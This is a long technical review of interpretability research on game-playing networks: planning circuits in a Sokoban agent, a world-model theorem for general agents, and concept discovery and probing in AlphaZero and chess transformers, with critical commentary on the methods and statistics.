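After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 percent of new levels. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96 percent, and an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84 percent. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour: an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time. To test whether more time helped, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its success rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5 percent. A simpler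 recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve. The extra computation evidently helps, but the success rate doesn't show what the network computes.

### An arrow for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own copy of the agent, which solved 97.3 percent of new levels. They tested two labels for every square. One is the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and the other is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. Researchers have to let the agent finish the level and then work backwards to find these labels, because the rules of Sokoban don't determine them.

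The smallest probes were linear and used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. Larger probes also used the activations for the eight surrounding squares. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each of the five labels. The table shows the average of these scores, with probes on the raw observation as the baseline.

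| Label and probe input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction, nine squares | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction, nine squares | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is very weak because its probe receives only what is on that square, such as a wall or a box, whereas the activations for the square can contain information from the whole level. The nine-square baseline scores about twice as high. A simple rule, such as "push each box along the shortest open route to the nearest target", would be a stronger baseline because it might predict many pushes correctly.

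Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained linear probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only modestly better than probes on the raw observation, despite having 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes. A map of arrows therefore describes the activations better than a list of moves.

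The labels are partly specific to Sokoban. In a small version of Pac-Man, probes found little evidence that the agent represents the direction in which it will next move onto each square. They did better when the label covered only the next 16 steps. Bush and colleagues suspect that even this label merely correlates with whatever concepts that agent uses to plan.

### How the arrows change over time

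To see the plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, or 15 ticks, of 1,000 levels. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. The level did not change, so the improvement came from the network's own computation.

In hand-designed levels, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the first arrows led a box down a corridor where it would have blocked the way to another box. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that avoided this. These are selected examples, and saying that the network "evaluated" the first route takes some interpretation.

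In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another copy and measured the change on standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 percent of box pushes 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. They proposed that it does this to gain computing time.

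Several results support this explanation. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51 percent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 percent at matching times in other episodes. It then rose by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent usually needed the delay rather than the movement. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels.

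### Writing a different route

Bush and colleagues next used the probes to change the plan. To write an arrow on a square, they added the probe's weights for that arrow to the square's activations, the same kind of edit that had worked on Othello-GPT.

The researchers built 200 levels, counting rotations and reflections, in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In another 200, it could push one box to its target by a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a single arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also made edits with random vectors of similar size.

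| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied widely for the agent's route. In layer 3, their standard deviation across five sets of vectors was 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set worked in most levels. Almost any disturbance to the short route may sometimes send the agent along the other one. The box result in layer 3 is easier to interpret because the random vectors almost never worked there.

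The researchers wrote only one arrow on the long route. In their examples, the network filled in the rest, and after four steps the probe showed a connected path along that route. The edit seems to have changed the whole plan, not just the next move.

Those levels were simple, so Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024. They took 24,000 situations from difficult levels and tried to change a single direction in each. Edits with the box probe worked in 49.3 percent of cases, or 82.5 percent when they counted success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously ruin the level. Edits with the agent probe worked in only 7.1 and 20.7 percent. The agents, levels and edits all differed from those behind the 98.8 percent above, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they show that a label can steer a network reliably in levels built for the purpose and have much less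 effect elsewhere.

### From the probe to the weights

A probe combines many activations, and some of them may only correlate with the plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that many of the agent's channels show planned directions without a probe. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

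The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer. The researchers labelled 20 for box pushes, 10 for the agent's steps and 29 for combinations of directions, and they call these 59 the path channels. Another 16 represent the next move or the positions of targets, boxes and the agent, and 21 have no label.

To check the grouping, they erased what a set of channels had stored and let the network recompute those channels from the current observation. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

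Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the box probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own steps, editing the channels changed the action in 53.2 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. They attribute the remaining failures to moves where the agent was pushing a box, which the channels for its own steps don't determine.

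### Extending a route by one square

The network stores a route in its channels and builds it using the weights between them. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolutional layer applies around every square. Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that copy an arrow to the next square in the direction of the push, and others that copy it backward. Weaker kernels connect different directions, which allows a route to turn.

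Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The box is on A, the target is on E, and the agent has room to stand wherever it needs to in order to push the box.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| wall | wall | D |
| wall | wall | E (target) |

The correct pushes are right from A, right from B, down from C and down from D. The input switches on "right" at A, next to the box's starting point, and "down" at D, next to the target, and both stay at 1. At each update, an arrow contributes 0.8 of its activation to the same direction on a neighbouring square, or 0.3 if the route turns there. Activations cannot exceed 1.

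| Arrow | Start | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right at B | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Down at C | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Down at D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first update, the arrow at A extends forward to B, and the arrow at D extends backward to C. In the second, the two halves of the route strengthen each other where they meet. B receives 0.8 from A and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from C, for a total of 1.04, which the limit reduces to 1. C gets the same total from D and B.

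The forward kernel would also copy "down" from D onto the target, where the route should end. In the real network, negative signals from targets, boxes and walls cancel this extra copy. Its updates are also more complicated, with gates that control how much each activation changes.

### Competing routes

If a box could go right or down, both arrows may appear on its square. The kernels between short-term channels for different directions are mostly negative, so each arrow weakens the others and strengthens itself. Suppose each update multiplies a direction's value by 1.5 and subtracts the other direction's old value. If right starts at 0.6 and down at 0.5, the values become 0.4 and 0.15 after one update and 0.45 and −0.175 after two, so the small initial lead for right decides the direction.

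Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with two equally good routes. The network normally dropped one of them within two steps. When the researchers set the kernels between "box right" and "box down" to zero, both routes stayed active.

The same kernels that extend a route can also remove one. When a route runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels spread the negative value back along the route until another option takes over. To test this, the researchers took cases from 512 levels in which part of a route was about to fade and made the negative activations positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9 percent for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, including competition between directions.

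The network seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. This is usually the shorter route, because the kernels extend every route at about the same rate, so people might label the agent "prefers short routes". In one level, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes of 13 and 7 squares, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

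### What the weights add, and what they leave out

The probe's label covers only the next push from a square, so even a perfect score would not reveal whether the network also stores later pushes. Sometimes the agent has to push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. The network can store both pushes. Long-term channels, which predict pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, hold the later push, and it moves to a short-term channel once the first push is over.

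The weights also led to a successful prediction about larger levels. The network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 because the arrows faded along the route. Multiplying the kernels that update and maintain its stored activations by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. Multiplying by a larger factor could make the activations chaotic.

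Similar channels and kernels appeared in four more networks trained from different random weights, but the competition between directions was clear in most of them, not all. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides to switch back and forth between boxes, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the route for no apparent reason.

The labels also fit the channels less closely than the diagrams suggest. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activations from the current level and the agent's future moves. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66.4 percent for box channels and 48.0 percent for combined channels. The second figure is not far above the 40.2 percent for channels they couldn't label. They call these correlations lower bounds, since a simple formula cannot capture rejected routes or gradual changes.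 Some of the unlabelled channels may well contain information about the plan.

### Would reflexes look the same?

Suppose the agent had learned only reflexes, such as "if a box is left of a target with nothing in between, push it right". Its activations would still predict many future moves, because the current level makes those moves likely. The results can be compared with what such an agent should produce:

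| Test | Expected from reflexes alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for future pushes | Possibly a high score, since the level itself predicts many pushes | F1 of up to 0.95 |
| More ticks on an unchanged level | Little gain once information has crossed the level | Better predictions and more levels solved |
| One arrow written on a new route | A different move at that square, but no new arrows further along | A connected new route in the published examples |
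| Inspection of the weights | Links from patterns in the level to moves | Kernels that copy arrows in the direction of a push |

The probe scores hardly distinguish the two explanations. The benefit from extra ticks is better evidence, although a slow set of reflexes might also need several ticks. The route edits are also inconclusive, because the researchers kept writing "never" on the short route throughout the episode, so an agent with a reflex to avoid such squares could have ended up on the long one. The weights are the strongest evidence, because the kernels have the form needed to extend a route, and cutting or reversing their effects changes which routes remain.

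The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* gives an example of a label that passed only the first test. Two agents had to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding. A probe of one agent's activations predicted the other's corridor with an F1 score of 0.903 by the fifth step. Writing a different corridor into the activations slightly changed the next move's probabilities but had no lasting effect on behaviour. The network may use the information in another form or not at all.

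In Sokoban, the label "plan" is justified if it means a stored route that guides later moves. Bush and colleagues also require a planning agent to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. The network partly meets this condition by removing blocked routes, because it represents the fact that a push into a wall won't work. But it doesn't appear to calculate the reward for each route and pick the highest.

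In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. The 2025 study found two of the missing parts, competing routes and a mechanism that selects one. But the selection depends on how strongly each route is activated, and the experiment with routes of 13 and 7 squares shows that the strongest route isn't always the best.

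### A theorem about general agents

The extension kernels contain part of a model of Sokoban, since they represent that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to meet enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. This definition requires more than a representation of the current state, which some researchers in the dispute over Othello-GPT would already call a world model.

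The theorem assumes that the agent can fully observe the environment, which has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state must depend only on the current state and action, and must not change over time. Every state must also be reachable from every other state.

The agent receives a goal along with its observations and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. A goal can be a series of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then press the button", or a choice between several such series. For every goal with up to n subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent, then for n greater than 1

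|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with probability 0.5, a perfect agent (δ = 0) that handles 51 subgoals gives an error of at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to about 0.14. With 5,001 subgoals, the perfect agent's limit falls to 0.01.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between two goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for "in ten pulls, the door opens at most three times" or for "it opens more than three times", and its first action shows which it has chosen. A good agent chooses the more likely outcome. When the choice is repeated with other numbers in place of three, the number at which the agent switches goals gives an estimate of the probability.

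The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, their method still worked well for agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they performed well on long goals on average.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to the Sokoban agent, because that agent has one fixed task and can't receive new goals. Sokoban also breaks the theorem's assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because a box in a corner can never come out.

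Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show where the model is, because the method uses only the agent's choices, not its activations. Two networks that make the same choices yield the same model, even if one extends routes square by square and the other looks up answers in a huge table. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't establish how an agent uses the model, such as whether it plans with it.

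The theorem also doesn't determine which human labels fit. The researchers supply the list of states and actions, and the method recovers the probability that each action leads from one state to another. If they renamed every state and action one-to-one, as in the game with lava and water, the method would recover the same probabilities under the new names. A recovered model could predict exactly what happens after a push without containing anything that corresponds to "box", "route" or "blocked corridor".

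## Chess concepts that have no human name

A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already described. Sparse dictionaries can find other features, but an annotator who sees no pattern in a feature's examples labels the feature "not interpretable", and nobody studies it further. A network that plays better than any person may use concepts that both methods miss.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's chess network for concepts that humans have no name for. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025. Their best-known example of a machine's idea is move 37 in AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They accept that a surprising move may come from calculation alone. It may also come from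 knowledge that people lack or from a new way of using familiar knowledge, and they count both as superhuman knowledge. So a "new concept" in their sense can be an unusual combination of old ones.

### Finding a direction without a label

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful with the irrelevant parts removed. They represent it as a direction v in the activations of one layer. AlphaZero's search supplies the examples, because it explores many lines of play from a position and ends up preferring one. They pair the preferred line with a rejected one and solve

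minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list at the same step of the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of the numbers in v, and keeping it small sets most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer had three activations, with these values over two steps:

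| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Step 2 | (3, 1, 5) | (1, 2, 2) |

The direction v = (1, 0, 0) gives values of 2 and then 3 for the preferred line, and 1 and 1 for the rejected line, so it meets both conditions using only one activation. A list of zeros would also meet the conditions as written, with the smallest possible total, so the calculation needs another requirement, such as a minimum gap.

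Schut and colleagues add rejected lines that branch off later, after one move, two moves and so on. For plans that work by preventing something, they reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally.

Finding such a direction is not yet evidence of a concept, because a line of fifteen positions would give at most about 150 comparisons, and in a layer with 16,384 activations some direction will satisfy almost any set of that many. The direction must also work in other positions, so Schut and colleagues looked for ones where the same v ranks AlphaZero's preferred line higher at every step. They call these positions prototypes of the concept.

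Even this doesn't rule out the possibility that the direction tracks only how good a position is for AlphaZero. AlphaZero chooses lines with a better predicted result, so such a direction would separate chosen from rejected lines in nearly every position.

### Concepts that another network can learn

The next step helps to exclude such directions. Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's top move on fewer than 20 percent of a concept's prototypes. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If v meant only "good for me", its prototypes would be ordinary positions, and students trained on them should do no better than students trained on random ones.

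Students that trained on prototypes did better on the held-out prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate directions.

However, students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions did, so part of the benefit was general. The prototypes may teach more overall, for instance because they come from sharper positions, and a student can learn a lot from them without learning one particular concept.

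### New compared with what?

Schut and colleagues also tried to ensure that the concepts were new to people. They took their starting positions from AlphaZero's games, choosing ones where two late versions, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late.

They also ran the network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions in layer 19 and 6,771 in layer 23, while human games covered 7,857 and 6,544. The raw inputs covered almost the same number (728 and 730), which they take as a sign that the difference doesn't come from more varied positions. But a count of input directions doesn't measure how pieces are combined, which can differ greatly between two collections even if both use the same pieces on the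 same squares.

For each concept they then calculated

novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games

The researchers rebuilt v from a limited number of the main directions in each collection and kept the concept only if the result was positive for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

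The score measures whether AlphaZero's activations in human games resemble v, not whether people know the idea. Players may know a plan but rarely use it because it is risky or hard to carry out. A direction found in AlphaZero's games is also probably biased toward scoring higher on those games than on human ones. Scoring directions found the same way for well-known concepts would show how large that bias is.

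### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player, in three phases:

1. The player solved four puzzles per concept, without being told that the puzzles belonged to concepts or which belonged together.
2. The player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations.
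3. The player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

According to the preprint, the players worked at home and had two hours for each set of puzzles and one hour for the solutions. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's reasoning was wrong.

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change in share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 points |
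| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 points |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 points |

Every player improved, but nearly half of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first player. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small for these counts. Since scores change by whole puzzles and the changes add up to 11, the counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error implies.

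Randomly dividing the puzzles between phases 1 and 3 strengthens the design because it prevents the researchers from saving the easier ones for the end. With four puzzles per concept, one set could still be easier by chance.

The more serious gap is that the study reports no control group. Anyone who spends an hour with AlphaZero's solutions will notice that the answer is often a quiet, odd-looking move, and can look for such moves in the next set without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for unobvious ideas and so are harder to influence this way. That may be true, but a player who went from 0 to 5 correct answers evidently changed how they searched.

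The experiment with student networks included a comparison that the human study lacks. Some grandmasters could have studied random AlphaZero positions instead of prototypes, or studied one concept and then solved puzzles for another. If the grandmasters had learned the concepts, they should have improved most on puzzles for the concepts they studied. Asking players to sort new puzzles by concept would be a more direct test, because someone can find a good move without recognising what it has in common with other moves.

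Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, but later authors cite it less cautiously. Lin and colleagues, for example, list it as having identified machine-specific concepts that can be passed on to humans. The study found that four players agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' description but doesn't establish it.

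### Putting the concepts into words

The method produces a list of numbers and a set of puzzles, but no description. Schut and colleagues wrote the descriptions themselves afterwards. They describe one concept as the use of tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces.

In one puzzle for a concept with no human name, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, which provokes a black pawn to h6, and only then retreats to e3. A few moves later, white gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves black's king weak, and would be lost if the pawn weren't there. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later pushes a pawn in front of its own king. The player who studied this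 concept called that plan "not natural", and solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

The individual plans are clear and instructive, but the description of what they share is so broad that it would fit many strong games. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element is not immediately obvious. They calculated how the concept relates to known ones, such as control of space. They took a positive link in one direction as a sign that the plan gains space, and explained a negative link in the other by saying that space is easier to gain when a player has little of it. Both explanations make sense, but they came after the result, and different signs could have been explained just as sensibly.

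A description of a chess idea can be tested by using it to classify new positions. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, do this by writing each idea as a short program that returns true or false for any position. They took 100 positions from master games and used Stockfish to play on from them. This produced three groups of positions: those that kept the advantage of the best move, those that followed a weaker move, and those that began with the best move but lost the advantage through a later mistake. They gave a language model four positions from each of the first two groups, and it proposed ideas that separated them. They then tested each idea on eight new positions from each of the three groups and scored it by the lowest of its three accuracies.

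Eight language models averaged only 7.9 percent. A typical failure was "Black has a pawn on d6", which separated the examples but was still true after the advantage had gone. The average rose to 23.5 percent when the models chose from ideas that had already passed a test on 200,000 other positions. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and preferred the higher-scoring one 60.8 percent of the time, with a margin of error that just includes 50 percent. Approval from strong players, such as the grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's plans, is therefore limited evidence that a description will hold in new positions.

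The same work shows that an idea can lack a name and still have an exact definition. One of the programs calculates the percentage of each side's legal moves that would put the moving piece in danger, and returns true if the opponent's percentage exceeds the player's by 12 points or more. Players have no common term for this. Press and Golubev note that their score doesn't show whether an engine reasons with an idea. A description of one of AlphaZero's concepts could be tested in the same way, by checking whether it is true of new prototypes and false of similar positions where v does not favour the preferred line.

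### Do human concepts fade with depth?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) conclude that human concepts become harder to find in a chess network's deep layers, which might happen if those layers work with concepts that people lack. They studied a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers that plays at grandmaster level without search, and trained probes for six strategic concepts on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. One concept was the knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to drive away. The labelled positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions sorted by theme.

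Accuracy reached about 85 percent in the early layers but was typically between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as "alien". They also collected 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 annotate them. The table shows how two kinds of linear probe, both trained on ordinary chess, performed on each kind of position. The sparse probe uses the method of Schut and colleagues, but contrasts positions with and without a concept.

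| Concept | Sparse probe, ordinary | Sparse probe, Chess960 | Logistic probe, ordinary | Logistic probe, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
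| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |

Lomasov and colleagues attribute the falls to memorised patterns and report them as 10 to 20 percent. Across all 18 comparisons, including those with a third, nonlinear probe, the falls range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four are above 10.

The margins of error are large. If the outpost test used the 40 positions with outposts and 40 without, an accuracy of 72 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Accuracy fell in every comparison, so some overall fall is likely. But the differences between concepts are too small to interpret, and the new positions also came from different games and had different annotators.

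### What the chosen move gives away

Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline for the input alone or for an untrained network. The missing input baseline matters especially here because the network receives a position followed by a move, then evaluates that move. The researchers recorded activations for the move the network chose, and they applied their linear probes only at the place in the sequence where the network evaluates it.

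Several of the labels come close to describing a move. A position that illustrates advancing the f, g and h pawns presumably favors that advance. If the network chooses a pawn move on the g-file, a probe could predict the label from that move alone, without any representation of strategy. The table fits this explanation, since both probes are more accurate on ordinary chess for the four themes that name a type of piece or a group of pawns than for the other two.

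The fall with depth would then be unsurprising, because early layers still contain a nearly direct copy of the move, and later layers replace it with an estimate of how good the move is. The fall on Chess960 could have the same cause, since a network that plays worse there will less often choose a move that matches the theme. A probe given only the chosen move, and no activations, would test all of this with little compute.

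A similar network does play less accurately from unfamiliar starts. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56.3 percent of ordinary test positions and 22.7 percent of Chess960 starting positions. But opening positions usually offer many good moves, and the share of its moves that were among Stockfish's top ten fell only from 94.2 to 88.8 percent.

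Their network also made legal moves in 96.5 percent of the Chess960 starts. On boards with up to fifteen white knights, unlike anything in its training, 90.2 percent of its moves were legal, although only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice. Memorised positions cannot explain this, so the network must have learned rules for moving pieces that carry over to new boards. Legal moves can't establish whether it also learned strategic concepts that carry over.

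### Lost, or harder to read?

Lomasov and colleagues' nonlinear probe received the activations for the whole sequence, including those that the logistic probe used, so with suitable weights it could have reproduced the logistic probe's answers. Instead, it scored 12 to 17 points lower on ordinary chess for every concept. It failed to learn how to extract information that was there, probably because it had too few examples or too strong a penalty on its weights. The linear probes in layer 15 could also have missed information that was there.

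A linear probe on 1,024 activations can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 training positions, so it easily learns chance patterns in the sample. When Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on Chess960 alone, with at most 32 examples of a concept at a time, the probes were often less accurate than those trained only on ordinary chess. They suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret, but the shortage of examples would also lower accuracy.

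*Playing Dumb* (2026) used far more data to probe Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3 that also predicts human moves at a chosen skill level. For each of 172 concepts, it used up to 5,000 positions with the concept and as many without. Probe accuracy after each of the network's two transformer blocks stayed roughly the same from the weakest skill setting to the strongest. Although this comparison varies skill and not depth, and Maia-2 learned from human games, the result counts against a general rule that stronger play makes human concepts harder to detect in a network.

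Even with ample data, a low linear score in layer 15 could mean that the network had lost the information or encoded it nonlinearly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* leaves the same question open for the concepts that became harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers. A network may discard a fact after using it, so a low score doesn't show that the network uses concepts foreign to humans, or identify what it represents instead.

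### Late layers in other networks

Other networks don't show a general decline. In AlphaZero, mate threats became easier to read through all the layers, and in the Go networks, words from players' comments were easiest to predict from later layers. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's preferences for Stockfish's concepts fluctuated widely up to layer 5 and were mostly stable from layer 6 to layer 10.

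The closest comparison uses themes from the same Strategic Test Suite, on which Schut and colleagues checked their method before searching for unnamed concepts. In AlphaZero's last layers, the directions they found held for about 90 to 100 percent of the test cases. But they tested whether a direction separates the best line in a themed position from a worse line, while Lomasov and colleagues tested whether activations separate positions with a theme from positions without it. A direction that represents only how good a position is for the player could pass Schut and colleagues' test, so the high scores don't prove that the last layers still represent the themes. The same problem applies to the unnamed concepts, which come from the same late layers and the same kind of contrast. The evidence that they represent something more specific depends on the experiments with student networks and the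 four grandmasters.
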